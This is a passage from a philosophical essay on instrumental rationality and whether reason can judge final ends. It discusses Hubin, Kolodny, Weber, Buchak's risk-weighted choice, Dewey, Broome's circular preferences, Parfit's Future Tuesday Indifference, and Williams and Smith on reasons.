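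Hubin thinks that critics such as Korsgaard are really worried about where reasons come from. If there is a reason for an end, there is normally a reason for the means, but it is not obvious how the means could acquire a reason if the end has none. Hubin answers with an analogy from the philosophy of law. A statute is valid because a more basic law authorises it, and that law may depend on another. Hans Kelsen held that the most basic law must be valid too, and that we presuppose its validity. H. L. A. Hart replied that the basic rule is neither valid nor invalid. People in the society accept the rule, and calling a law "valid" just means that it meets the rule's tests. Similarly, it makes no sense to ask whether the standard metre bar in Paris is the right length in metres.

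Hubin compares a person's ultimate ends to Hart's basic rule. These ends are facts about her psychology, neither rational nor irrational in themselves, and an action is rationally advisable if it is suitably related to them. This makes judgements of rational advisability objective in the ordinary sense. Whether Amelia should confront her mother, for example, depends on Amelia's values and not on those of whoever is judging.

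The drawback is that calling an act "rationally advisable" no longer does much to recommend it. Hubin compares the term to "legally valid", since a person can accept that a law is valid while thinking its validity irrelevant to what she should do. He says he would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons they have on his theory. So he answers Hampton by giving up the authority she says the norm must have. His position is consistent, but it doesn't capture everything people mean when they call Bill irrational, since they usually think he ought to do something about it.

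### A comparison with deduction

*Defending Instrumental Reason* (1998) replies to Hampton by comparing reasoning about means with deductive reasoning. If Alice believes that it is raining and that the match stops whenever it rains, she ought to conclude that the match has stopped or give up one of those beliefs. Few people find this metaphysically mysterious. The paper argues that the norms of instrumental reasoning are no more problematic, and that how they motivate people has a similarly natural explanation. It does not extend this defence to moral reasoning.

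The comparison has force, because a sceptic about value presumably wants to go on reasoning. But the norm about Alice's beliefs also applies to her whatever she wants. If it is a real "ought", it is a second categorical ought, and someone who believes in objective final ends will ask for a third, about final ends. One could reply that logic only concerns what follows from what, and that whether Alice ought to believe what follows is a separate question. But then the corresponding facts about means would only concern what leads to what, and whether she ought to take the means would also be a separate question.

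Some philosophers think that the connection with belief is more than a comparison. On their view, which the encyclopedia calls cognitivism, intending to do something involves believing that you will do it. Suppose Alice intends to be healthy, and so believes that she will be. If she also believes that she will be healthy only if she intends to eat vegetables, then logic commits her to believing that she intends to eat them. If she doesn't intend to, her fault lies in her beliefs, and no separate norm about means is needed. The main difficulty is that people can intend to do things without believing they will. In Michael Bratman's example, a man intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home but isn't confident that he will, because he knows that he tends to go on "autopilot" once he is on his bicycle. The view also has to explain why Alice would be irrational, and not just mistaken, if she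 were wrong about what she intends.

Another option is to say that the norm has no further justification and needs none. Finlay attributes this view to Hampton and also cites Stephanie Beardman's *The Special Status of Instrumental Reasons* (2007) on the point. But a moralist could equally say that the wrongness of torture needs no further justification. A Humean who wants to assume as little as possible, and so accepts only the norm about means, must therefore explain what gives instrumental reasons a special status. The best explanation so far is Dreier's, that nobody could deliberate without them.

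### Whether incoherence is contrary to reason

Philosophers who agree that incoherent people violate some requirement still disagree about whether there is always a reason to be coherent. Broome, one of the main defenders of the wide form, pointed out that having *a* reason to be coherent would not explain the requirement, since other reasons could outweigh it and incoherence would then not always be a violation.

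Niko Kolodny has challenged the requirement's defenders to say what reason there is to be coherent. A reason for a belief normally shows that the belief is likely to be true, and a reason for an intention normally shows that the action is worth doing. A reason for coherence would have to apply to beliefs and intentions together, and it is not clear what could do that. On his account, when we tell Bill that he is being irrational, we point out a change that he already thinks he has reason to make. The requirement seems to have authority because Bill's own opinions about his reasons seem to him to have it.

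This account has trouble with people who become coherent by acting against their own judgement. Suppose a woman intends to kill her boss and knows she ought to give up the plan, but instead decides to poison the office coffee, which she believes is the only way to carry it out. She is doing what she thinks she ought not to do, but she now satisfies the norm about means.

Benjamin Kiesewetter suggests a different explanation, which Kolodny also explored. On this view, whenever a person is incoherent, she has a particular attitude she ought not to have, or lacks one she ought to have. The would-be murderer who refuses to pick up a gun, for example, ought not to intend the murder. This is harder to show when the end is optional. If two cans of beans are equally good, a shopper may intend to take the left one, though it is not true that she ought to. If she then doesn't intend to reach for it,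 it is hard to say which of her attitudes is at fault. One reply is that choosing the left can gives her a reason to take it that tips the balance. But this is bootstrapping again, and it is less convincing when what the person has chosen is to commit a murder.

Joseph Raz holds that people can be incoherent without going against any reason. He takes incoherence to be a sign that someone's capacity for rational thought is working poorly, just as blurred vision is a sign of poor eyesight. Good eyesight is valuable, but it doesn't follow that seeing clearly is valuable on every occasion, and a murderer's efficiency has no value. Critics object that assessing how well people are functioning does not explain why they feel some pressure to resolve their own incoherence when they notice it. John Brunero relates the fault in incoherence to what beliefs and intentions are for. If Alice intends to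 be healthy but does not intend the means she believes she must intend, then either that belief is false or her intention will fail, so they cannot both succeed.

Those who think there is always a reason to be coherent tend to appeal to something valuable. Bratman argues that coherence is part of governing oneself, and that we have an intrinsic reason to govern ourselves. This might satisfy Kolodny, but it does not help a sceptic about final ends, because it treats self-government as valuable for its own sake. Sylvan remarks in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* that theorists who accept requirements of coherence rarely exclude instrumental coherence, and cites Hampton for a thoroughly non-instrumental view. A Humean cannot adopt that view without giving up the asymmetry thesis.

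### Which readings the objection reaches

Hampton's argument does not affect the causal reading. Finlay imagines someone watching a documentary about a crime who exclaims, "The murderer should have used a gun!" The viewer may be right about what would have worked, and she doesn't have to think that reason required the murderer to do anything. Her remark doesn't depend on the norm in the first premise, so she can make it whether or not there are any categorical oughts.

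The argument affects the coherence reading only if calling Alice inconsistent implies that she ought to change. If Raz or Brunero is right, we can call her incoherent by a clear standard and leave open whether she has any reason to meet it. The judgement is then objective in the same way as the judgement that a chess move is illegal. But a defender of the asymmetry thesis who tells Alice that she *ought* to resolve the inconsistency relies on a norm that applies whatever Alice wants. The defender can say that deliberation requires this norm but not norms about ends. That is a reasonable ground for treating them differently in practice, but it doesn't explain how this norm could be true if nothing could make norms about ends true.

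The unqualified reading is the most open to objection. On the desire-based principle, everyone ought to do what will satisfy their strongest desires, whatever those are. If a man wants above all to kill his rival and a gun is the only way, the principle implies that he ought to use the gun, whereas the wide form implies only that he ought either to use it or to abandon the murder. Hubin can say that using the gun is advisable in light of the man's values and still urge him to put it down, but only because "advisable" in his theory doesn't settle what anyone ought to do without qualification.

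## Why choosing among means draws on ends

Alice's choice between two ointments was easy because they differed only in how often they clear a rash. Suppose that ointment A, the more reliable one, also costs ten times as much, stings, and very occasionally leaves a scar. A still clears rashes more often than B. But whether A is the better ointment for Alice now depends on how much she cares about money, pain and scars, and her doctor can't find that out from the trial results.

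If the best means to an end were just the one most likely to achieve it, judgements about the best means would be purely factual, but they would often be useless as advice. The surest way for a town council to prevent road deaths is to ban vehicles. Councillors who want fewer deaths don't think a ban is the best means, because they also want shops to have food and ambulances to arrive. Finlay handled the same difficulty in the case of the fugitive Max by adding an end that the original sentence left out.

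People who ask for the best means to an end usually want to compare the options on everything they care about, not just the end they mentioned. The causal reading makes "a lower speed limit prevents deaths" objective, but it doesn't yet do the same for "a lower speed limit is the best way to prevent deaths".

### What scientists can tell a person who has to choose

The sociologist Max Weber made this distinction in 1904, when he and two colleagues took over a journal that published both social science and criticism of public policy. Many economists of the time hoped to derive recommendations from economics itself. Weber (1904) replied in *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* that an empirical science can never supply binding norms but can still help a good deal when someone has to choose.

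A scientist can estimate how likely a measure is to achieve its purpose. If nothing would achieve it in present conditions, she can criticise the end indirectly, as pointless to pursue for now. She can also work out the measure's other effects, and so what people would have to give up in other values to achieve the end. Suppose a lower speed limit would prevent three deaths a year and add four minutes to the average journey to work. A traffic engineer can establish both figures, but she can't establish as an engineer that preventing the deaths is worth the extra minutes. Weber left that judgement to the person who acts, who has to choose by his own conscience and view of the world. A council can't avoid the choice by leaving the limit alone, since inaction also favours some values over others.

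Weber thought that scholars could also examine the ends, in a limited way, by working out which principles a person's aims presuppose and checking whether these are consistent. For example, the council might refuse to spend a million pounds on a junction that would save one life a year, but spend the same sum on a bridge that would save one life every two years. An analyst can ask what the bridge has in its favour. If the councillors say that only lives matter, they have contradicted themselves. The analyst can point this out, but on Weber's view she can't tell them, as a scientist, which principle to keep. He also thought that a policy halfway between those of two parties was no truer scientifically than either party's own.

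Weber's claim is narrower than the asymmetry thesis. He called the validity of ultimate values a matter of faith and denied that empirical science could investigate it, but he allowed that speculative philosophy might. Hammersley (2017) reports that social scientists now widely reject Weber's ideal of value neutrality, and argues that they do so mostly because they misunderstand it. An obvious objection to value neutrality is that an engineer who measures delays but not noise has already decided what matters. Weber agreed that values direct what scientists study. The length of a delay doesn't depend on who chose to measure it, but a list of drawbacks can be accurate in every item and still leave out what somebody cares about most.

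### When a reason for an end is a reason for the means

Some philosophers have tried to state what follows about a means from the end alone. They say that reasons "transmit" from ends to means, so that if there is reason to achieve an end, there is reason to do what achieves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests several simple principles of this kind, including these two:

- *Ought Necessity:* if you ought to achieve an end, and a certain means is necessary for it, you ought to take that means.
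- *Ought Sufficiency:* if you ought to achieve an end, and a certain means is sufficient for it, you ought to take that means.

Weaker versions replace "ought" with "have a reason". Desire-based and value-based theorists can both accept such principles, which are neutral about what makes an end worth achieving. If one of these principles held without exception, a person could judge a means from an end and a causal fact, without considering anything else she cares about.

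Ought Sufficiency has exceptions, such as the flight to Alaska that costs more than the job there pays. One may say that the traveller has *some* reason to fly, which the cost outweighs. This kind of answer sounds less plausible in other cases. John Broome points out that a hungry man could end his hunger by eating a sandwich or by killing himself. Few people would say that he has even a slight reason to kill himself. Joseph Raz and Mark Schroeder reply that he may have one, and that mentioning it sounds odd only because the reasons against are so much stronger.

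A means can also defeat the end it serves. In an example from Ryan Millsap, Kenny has reason to bake a loaf and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette. Baking a giant loaf is one way to bake a loaf, but it would use up the flour he needs for the cake. So Kenny can't judge a way of making the loaf by looking only at the loaf.

Ought Necessity is harder to refute. Suppose a college can improve its policy only by a unanimous vote, and one old don resists every change, so the only way to improve it is to kill him. Ought Necessity then seems to imply that if the reformers ought to improve the policy, they ought to kill the don. A defender of the principle can answer that because improving the policy requires a killing, it is false that they ought to improve it. That saves the principle but makes it much less useful. The reformers can't use it to decide whether they ought to take the means,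 because they have to know what the means involves, and how bad that is, before they can say whether they ought to pursue the end.

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter raised a different difficulty with the case of Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book and has to accept the invitation to do so. Ought Necessity implies that he ought to accept. But if he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review. Suppose that if he declines, a less expert colleague will write a passable one, and that we score an excellent review at 10, a passable one at 6 and no review at 0. If Procrastinate has a 5% chance of finishing, accepting is worth 0.5 on average and declining is worth 6. Accepting would be the better choice only if his chance of finishing were above 60%.

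Jackson and Pargetter conclude that Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, and also that he ought to decline. Benjamin Kiesewetter objects that we should be reluctant to say that someone ought to do two things he can't do together. On this view Procrastinate ought to accept, and the principle stands. But the principle doesn't help an editor who knows Procrastinate decide whether to send him the book. Her decision depends on the scores as well as on the 5%. If she thought a passable review hardly better than none, and scored it at 0.4, she should send the book to Procrastinate. The scores express how much she cares about the possible results, and she can't derive them from facts about Procrastinate's habits.

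### Ten lives for certain

Averaging the scores also assumes an attitude to risk. Suppose the council can afford either to rebuild some junctions, which will certainly save ten lives, or to install a new warning system, which has an even chance of saving twenty-five lives or none. The warning system saves 12.5 lives on average. According to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, a person should choose the option whose possible outcomes have the highest average value to her, weighted by their probabilities. If every life counts equally, that option is the warning system.

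Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, defends a more permissive rule. It starts from the value of the worse outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability *p* of getting it:

value = *u*(worse) + *r*(*p*) × [*u*(better) − *u*(worse)].

Here *u* is how much the person values each outcome. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the rule gives the ordinary average. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², an even chance gets a weight of only one quarter, and the ranking of the two policies changes.

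| Policy | Value if *r*(*p*) = *p* | Value if *r*(*p*) = *p*² |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild junctions: ten lives for certain | 10 | 10 |
| Warning system: even chance of twenty-five lives | 12.5 | 6.25 |

Squaring the probability is equivalent to judging a gamble by the worse of two independent tries. The worse of two tries with the warning system would save twenty-five lives only if both succeeded, which has a probability of one quarter.

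Two councillors who use these two rules could agree on the possible outcomes of each policy and how likely they are, and both could say that they want to save as many lives as possible. They could still disagree about which policy is the best means.

One explanation is that they don't have the same end. Perhaps the cautious councillor values extra lives less as the total rises. If that is why she prefers the junctions, she must value twenty-five lives less than twice as much as ten, and so care less about the last fifteen people than about the first ten. She may honestly deny that she does. Buchak illustrates the difference between valuing extra gains less and avoiding risk with two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin-flip for $100. One needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. The other would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but doesn't want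 to risk ending up with nothing.

Some common preferences don't fit expected utility, however the outcomes are valued. In a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If getting nothing is worth 0, $1 million is worth *x* and $5 million is worth *y*, then under expected utility the first preference requires 0.10*y* > 0.11*x*. The second requires *x* > 0.89*x* + 0.10*y*, which simplifies to 0.11*x* > 0.10*y*. These inequalities can't both be true. Buchak's rule with *r*(*p*) = *p*² allows both preferences if, for example, *y* is twice *x*.

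A defender of expected utility can still say that the outcomes need a fuller description. Saving nobody after passing up the chance to save ten people for certain may seem worse to the cautious councillor than saving nobody when nothing could have been done. If she counts that difference as equivalent to more than five lives, the average value of the warning system falls below ten, and she is maximising expected utility. Her attitude to risk is then part of her ends, which suits the asymmetry thesis because the councillors disagree about ends and not about means. But she may insist that she cares only about how many people live. If we add an end whenever her choices don't fit the ends she mentions, we are no longer discovering what she wants.

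The other explanation is that the councillors share an end and one of them is irrational. In *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book of the same title, Briggs (2015) describes the idea that ideal rationality is neutral about risk as a central commitment of the orthodox theory. A blog post, *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), supports this idea on the ground that people who violate expected utility theory rank actions out of line with their own estimates of the actions' value. The cautious councillor estimates that the warning system will save 12.5 lives, yet she ranks it below a policy that will save ten. She can reply that an average is a good estimate of a total over many cases, but that the dispute is about whether it is also the right measure of a single gamble.

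Gambling does better in the long run, but this doesn't count against her, because she is cautious only about a choice that nobody will repeat. If a hundred towns faced this choice independently, the warning system would save more lives overall with a probability of about 97%. She would choose the warning systems in that case, because by her rule they are together worth about 1,180 lives, compared with 1,000 for the junctions.

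Buchak rejects both explanations. In her view, the function *r* represents how a person sets about realising her aims, rather than a belief or a desire, and rationality leaves it up to her. The best means then depends on an attitude that is not a final end, so a defender of the asymmetry thesis has to treat judgements about means as relative to that attitude as well as to ends. If rationality instead requires everyone to use averages, the judgement that the council ought to install the warning system relies on a norm that applies whatever anyone wants. Hampton's challenge to the instrumental norm would apply to that norm too. The thesis is easiest to defend if attitudes to risk count as ends, although the cautious councillor's description of herself is evidence against this.

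### Dewey on the cost of an end

In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), the American pragmatist John Dewey argued that it is irrational to fix an end before finding out what it would take to reach it and what would follow if one did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* describes someone walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. She could cross on a log, but the only one long enough is narrow at one end, her balance is poor, a fall would injure her badly, and a hungry-looking bear is on the far side. She decides that she doesn't want to go to the lake so much after all. Learning about the means has changed her view of the end, as it should change the college reformers' view of theirs.

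Deliberation can also change how much a person cares about different features of a thing. A man may usually put cheapness and durability above style when he buys a suit. But he needs this suit for job interviews, and if he gets the job he will have more money and perhaps different tastes. He can't use his old priorities to decide how much weight to give style now. Dewey thought he has to work this out as he compares the suits, and may come to care more about style as a result.

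Dewey's view of value judgements threatens the negative half of the asymmetry thesis. He treated these judgements as hypotheses, which people test by acting on them and finding out whether they value the results. A woman who loves ice cream but discovers that it makes her ill has evidence against her judgement that eating it is good. If all value judgements can be tested this way, judgements about ends are as open to evidence as judgements about means.

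Critics usually object that this account covers only the value of things as means. The ice cream was bad because it caused stomach aches, but the woman didn't learn from any experiment that stomach aches are bad. Similarly, the walker turned back because she didn't want to be hurt. Dewey conceded that judgement eventually reaches "the brute act of holding something dear". He added that a person may appraise on one occasion whatever she takes for granted on another.

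Stevenson (1963) sympathised with much of this. In *Facts and Values*, an essay collection that includes a discussion of Dewey's earlier books, he tries to make the claim more precise by separating several senses of "end". His example is Mr Smith, who wants to make a wooden box so that he can post something fragile. Smith doesn't want the box *wholly* for its own sake, but if he enjoys carpentry he may want it *partly* for its own sake. Stevenson thinks that people often want things partly for their own sake, but rarely want anything wholly for its own sake, at least once they have thought about it. Even music is something they want partly because it helps them to relax.

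Stevenson uses Dewey's phrase "end in view" for something a person provisionally treats as settled while he looks for ways to get it. Once Smith has designed his box, the design guides him in buying wood and sharpening tools, although he wants the box mainly for posting the parcel. He will reconsider the box if the wood proves hard to find or his friend doesn't want the present. A more serious case is a college teacher who can keep his job only by hiding his opinions from his colleagues and teaching his students half-truths. He has to ask whether the job is worth keeping on those terms, as well as how to keep it.

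Stevenson is explaining Dewey on these points, but he disagrees with him about how closely ethics resembles science. Dewey described deliberation as an imaginary rehearsal in which we picture the results of each course of action, and our liking or aversion "stamps" them as good or bad. Stevenson says this stamping has no exact counterpart in science. Two teachers could agree about everything that would follow from keeping quiet, yet one might resign while the other stayed. In Stevenson's terms, they would disagree in attitude but not in belief.

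Stevenson's reply seems right. Facts about means give people good grounds for revising an end, but only in light of other things they care about, and Dewey's examples all follow this pattern. Dewey is still right that ends can change as people learn about the means, and this matters for the positive half of the thesis. If Alice's ends are likely to change in this way, "the best means to what Alice wants" may pick out one action before she deliberates and another afterwards.

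### Making a vague end specific

Sometimes a person can't look for means until she has decided more exactly what she wants. Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about means and not about ends. In the 1960s, the philosopher Aurel Kolnai argued that we deliberate about ends too. David Wiggins later argued that the Greek phrase translated as "means" is broader, and covers whatever would count as achieving an end as well as what would cause it. On his reading, someone who wants an enjoyable holiday mostly needs to work out what *would be* an enjoyable holiday for her, which is harder than finding the train times. Henry Richardson developed the idea into a general account of reasoning about final ends, in which people make a vague end more specific and test the result by how well it fits with the rest of what they value.

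Suppose the council's end is safe roads. This might mean roads on which as few people as possible die, or roads that a child can cross alone. Steel barriers along the main street might prevent four deaths a year by stopping people from crossing, while a lower speed limit might prevent three and let children walk to school. The barriers are the better means to the first version, and the speed limit to the second. Until the council chooses a version, there may be no fact about which is the better means to safe roads.

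Choosing a version of the aim differs from discovering a cause, since the engineers have already reported what each measure would do. It also differs from picking a new end at random. A councillor who says "What we really wanted was for children to be able to get about" takes herself to have understood the original aim better, and some versions would plainly misunderstand it, such as roads that are safe only for lorries. Richardson's test of fit gives her something to reason with, but it may allow several versions, and it relies on her other ends, which may be just as vague.

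A defender of the asymmetry thesis can classify all this as deliberation about ends and keep her claim about means. But her claim no longer covers much of what people ordinarily call working out how to get what they want. When an end is less definite, fewer questions about means have factual answers.

### Judgements relative to a complete ranking

Suppose, then, that the council's ends are fully definite. It ranks all possible outcomes by everything it cares about, including deaths, journey times, money and noise, so that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is indifferent. It also ranks gambles, so it can compare saving ten lives for certain with an even chance of saving twenty-five. An action is then best if the council ranks its possible outcomes, taken together with their probabilities, at least as high as those of any alternative.

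The possible outcomes of each action and their probabilities are matters of fact. Given those facts, the ranking determines which action to choose. An engineer who thinks the council cares far too much about journey times can still work out that, by its own ranking, it should leave the speed limit alone. Her judgement is objective in the ordinary sense, because it doesn't depend on her own attitudes. But it doesn't give anyone who rejects the ranking a reason to leave the limit alone.

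Real councils and people don't rank every possible outcome against every other, but some comparisons between means don't depend on the missing rankings. If one junction design saves more lives than another, costs less, delays nobody and is no worse in any other respect, it is better for anyone who wants those things, whatever weight they give to each. When a comparison does depend on the missing rankings, there is no fact about which means is best until somebody decides what matters more. There may also be no best means for someone whose preferences run in a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and whether such preferences are irrational is a question about ends.

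People seldom mention how they rank ends when they recommend a means, and they don't need to while everyone shares the ranking. Weber noticed that disputes over factory inspection and poor relief could look purely technical because nearly everyone took the goals for granted. In a town where everyone ranks lives, delays and costs the same way, "the lower limit is the best measure" can look like a finding of traffic engineering. Its dependence on that ranking becomes apparent when a new resident would accept a longer drive to work for a quiet street.

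## Whether reason can find fault with a final end

A person can choose among means by ranking everything she cares about only if her preferences can be ranked. If she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, she will prefer another option to whichever one she takes. Many philosophers call such preferences irrational. They can do so without saying which preference is mistaken, so this is about the weakest claim that a critic of the asymmetry thesis can make about final ends.

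### A circle of preferences

John Broome, in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), distinguishes two ways of following Hume. An extreme Humean holds that no preference is ever irrational. A moderate Humean agrees about single preferences but thinks that some *patterns* of preference are irrational. She accepts a constraint on means, that if someone prefers the result of A to the result of B, and has no other preference between A and B, they should not prefer B to A. She also accepts constraints of consistency, such as transitivity, which makes it irrational to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

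Transitivity is easy to defend. Someone who violates it would pay a small sum to exchange C for B, another to exchange B for A, and a third to exchange A for C. He would then have C again and less money. We can say that something has gone wrong without saying what is worth wanting, which makes the moderate view attractive to a defender of the asymmetry thesis.

Broome argues that the moderate view is unstable. His example is a traveller, Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But if the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering. Maurice explains that it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and sit at home, whereas there is nothing cowardly about turning down Rome. He therefore counts staying at home as two different outcomes, and his preferences form a line:

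home (having turned down Rome) > Rome > mountains > home (having turned down the mountains).

People whose preferences seem to run in a circle can often give a sensible explanation for them. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest chooses a large apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when offered the two apples, she chooses the small one. She isn't confused, because she is leaving the large one for her host.

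Unfortunately, anyone can escape the charge of inconsistency in this way. Three options make three pairs to choose between. If we describe each outcome partly by what the person turned down, those three choices involve six different outcomes, and each appears in only one choice. A pattern of choices can violate transitivity only if some outcome appears in more than one of them, so no pattern can now violate it. Transitivity still applies to comparisons like the one between Maurice's two ways of staying at home, but nobody could offer him that choice.

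Broome considers two ways to limit the escape. We could count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could count them as different anyway, but require people to be indifferent between them unless they differ in that way. Under either rule, Maurice is not irrational if it is rational to care about cowardice, but a man who simply likes home better when Rome was the alternative may be. But both rules imply that some preferences are irrational however well they fit with a person's others, which Humeans deny. Broome concludes that a moderate Humean must either become extreme or stop being a Humean.

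James Dreier replied that we can ask Maurice. If he cares about what he is turning down, his preferences are rational. If he hadn't noticed the circle, or noticed it and didn't care, they are irrational. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) objects that in general we would have to ask everyone about every outcome, not just one. Its example is a woman whose preferences run in the same circle because she gets homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home, so we would have to ask her about Rome, not about home. Dreier could accept having to ask more questions. It is more awkward for him that the man who likes home better when Rome was the alternative also passes the test, provided that he is sincere. A Humean may be content with that, but then she can criticise only people who don't care about the differences that would excuse them.

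The same paper answers Broome differently. Decision theory, it argues, assumes a description that already contains everything the person cares about. If Maurice's three original outcomes are a complete description, he is irrational, and if the finer description is complete, he isn't. He can't say that both are complete, and decision theory doesn't tell us which to use. The paper grants that an argument against Humeans might still succeed at the earlier stage of deciding what to include in the description. This reply protects decision theory better than it protects the Humean. Still, Broome's argument doesn't establish that there are truths about which differences it is rational to care about, since an extreme Humean can stop calling anyone's preferences inconsistent.

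### Pain on a Tuesday

Derek Parfit gave an example of a difference that seems plainly irrational to care about. He imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains as most people do, and equally about every part of his future, except that he doesn't care at all what happens to him on future Tuesdays. If he has to choose between a mild pain on Monday or Wednesday and agony on Tuesday, he chooses the agony. He has no false beliefs about the agony, and knows it will hurt as much as on any other day.

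This man's preferences can be transitive, because he gives pains on Tuesdays no weight and ranks all others by how bad they are. He may also be good at choosing means. If he is irrational, the fault must lie in what he wants. Parfit thought it did, because the man has a reason not to prefer the agony, which is much worse, and its falling on a Tuesday gives him no reason to prefer it. Realists conclude that at least one judgement about a final end is true independently of anyone's attitudes, namely that future agony is worth avoiding whatever day it falls on. One such judgement would refute the negative half of the asymmetry thesis.

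Parfit compared this attitude with the common one of caring less about a pain the further off it is. A delayed pain is just as painful and just as much one's own, so he thought delay was no reason to put off an ordeal if waiting would make it worse. But a sceptic can also use the comparison. Many people don't think it irrational to care slightly less about next year's toothache than about tomorrow's. They have to explain why it can be rational to care less about a pain because it will come next year, but not because it will come on a Tuesday.

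Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies to Parfit that the man seems irrational because we haven't imagined him in enough detail. A blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), describes the two versions of him that she considers. In the first, he stops being indifferent at midnight and spends Tuesday regretting the operation he arranged. It is almost as if a different person took over his body once a week, and we may be objecting to what the earlier person does to the later one.

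In the second version, some quirk of evolution has given the man, whom Street calls Indy, a weekly cycle. Throughout each Tuesday he feels pain but is indifferent to it. He doesn't dread it beforehand or mind it afterwards. Indy is very strange, but it is hard to say what mistake he is making.

*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* objects that Indy isn't the man Parfit described. If his captors locked him in a dungeon, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded the pain. So he may only be scheduling his pains for the day when they bother him least, as any sensible hedonist would. The post offers him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, caused by a machine that also makes him believe it is Wednesday. He isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays if he chooses the moderate suffering, and he no longer seems reasonable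 if he chooses the intense suffering.

The objection is right that Indy is a poor test of Parfit's claim, but the machine is a poor one too. A man who believes it is Wednesday will want the pain to stop, so he too is in conflict with the earlier self who agreed to it, and we may just be feeling sorry for him. A better case would be someone who suffers terribly on Tuesday, knows what day it is, and still doesn't mind. It isn't clear that anyone could do this, since minding a pain is a large part of suffering from it. If someone could, Street can ask what he has got wrong, and a realist will answer that he gave no weight to agony, which will only satisfy people who already thought he should.

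Even if Parfit is right about the man, few of the ends people actually disagree about need be mistaken. Parfit thought it no less rational to care most about the people one loves, or about creating something beautiful, than about one's own interests. He suggested that someone whose ambition is to set a record for time spent in a cave may be irrational, but he didn't think it was irrational in the nineteenth century to work to make Esperanto a world language. So one can accept his argument and still think that most choices of what to live for have no right answer.

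### Reasons within a person's reach

Bernard Williams argued in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979) that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from his existing motives. He counted loyalties, projects and patterns of feeling among these motives, as well as ordinary desires. Sound deliberation includes finding means and correcting false beliefs, so someone who wants gin and mistakes petrol for it has no reason to drink the petrol. It also includes imagining what something would be like, deciding which of two conflicting motives matters more, and working out what would count as, say, an entertaining evening.

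Williams's example is Owen Wingrave, a character from a Henry James story. Owen's family insists that there is a reason for him to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and reasoning clearly from what he cares about would never lead him to want to enlist. Williams thought that if the family means Owen has a reason to enlist despite this, their claim is either false or a misleading way of saying something else.

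Bernard Williams argued that a reason must be something a person could act on. Suppose Owen comes to believe he has a reason to enlist, and enlists because of it. If good deliberation from his existing motives led him to that belief, he could have reached the reason all along. If a stirring speech changed his mind instead, Williams asked why we should credit the change to reason and not to persuasion. John McDowell answered that someone with a bad upbringing may be unable to reason his way to seeing things correctly, and may need something more like a conversion, but that he could still see them correctly afterwards.

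Williams thought that people without such reasons could still be criticised. He discussed a man who treats his wife badly and has no motive that would lead him to stop. We can call this man ungrateful, selfish or brutal, but Williams thought it a kind of bluff to tell him that he also has a reason to be nicer. On this view, judgements about a person's reasons are objective in the ordinary sense, because they depend on that person's motives and not on the judge's. But they don't imply that anything is worth wanting regardless of one's motives.

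Schroeder, in *The Humean Theory of Reasons*, offers an argument for desire-based reasons that doesn't rely on claims about motivation. The fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie, who loves dancing, to go, but not for Bradley, who can't stand it. Something in their psychology explains the difference, and Schroeder proposes to explain all reasons in the same way. But it is much less obvious that Bill's reason to put out his cigarette for the sake of a child with asthma depends on anything in his psychology, and a realist will say that it doesn't.

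### Whether fully rational people would agree

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith also tied reasons to deliberation. He held that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberates well. This includes looking for general desires that would make sense of her particular ones, and giving up those that don't fit. Williams expected that people who started with different ends would still have different ends after doing all this. Smith claimed that they would converge, and that our ordinary talk of reasons presupposes this. If he is wrong about convergence, his view implies that there are no reasons of the kind people believe in.

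As evidence, Smith pointed out that moral argument often produces agreement, as it has over slavery. But many arguments over slavery concerned matters of fact, such as what enslaved people were capable of, so this agreement is weaker evidence about final ends than it may seem. People may also come to agree because they read the same books or fear the same laws. Better evidence would come from people who began with very different final ends, settled the facts, and then came to value the same things through argument alone. Even this might only reflect shared biology. Ancestors indifferent to their children's survival would have left few descendants, so we would expect humans to care about many of the same things whether or not reason requires it.

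Disagreement counts against convergence only if the people who disagree are coherent, agree about the facts, and have considered each other's arguments. Stevenson's two teachers, who agree about everything that would follow from keeping quiet but make opposite choices, come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Smith can say that one of them would change his mind with more thought. But his claim covers every fully rational agent, so a single exception would refute it. Philosophers often discuss a perfectly coherent version of the emperor Caligula, who knows all the facts and wants above all to torture people for fun. Smith has to show that this Caligula has failed to deliberate well. Smith can't do so by building concern for the victims into his definition of "fully rational", because that would assume what he needs to prove.

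The search for more coherent desires doesn't obviously lead people in one direction. Parfit imagines a man who cares about pain on every day except Tuesday, and nothing else he wants explains the exception. He could remove it by starting to care about pain on Tuesdays, or by ceasing to care about pain on the other six days.

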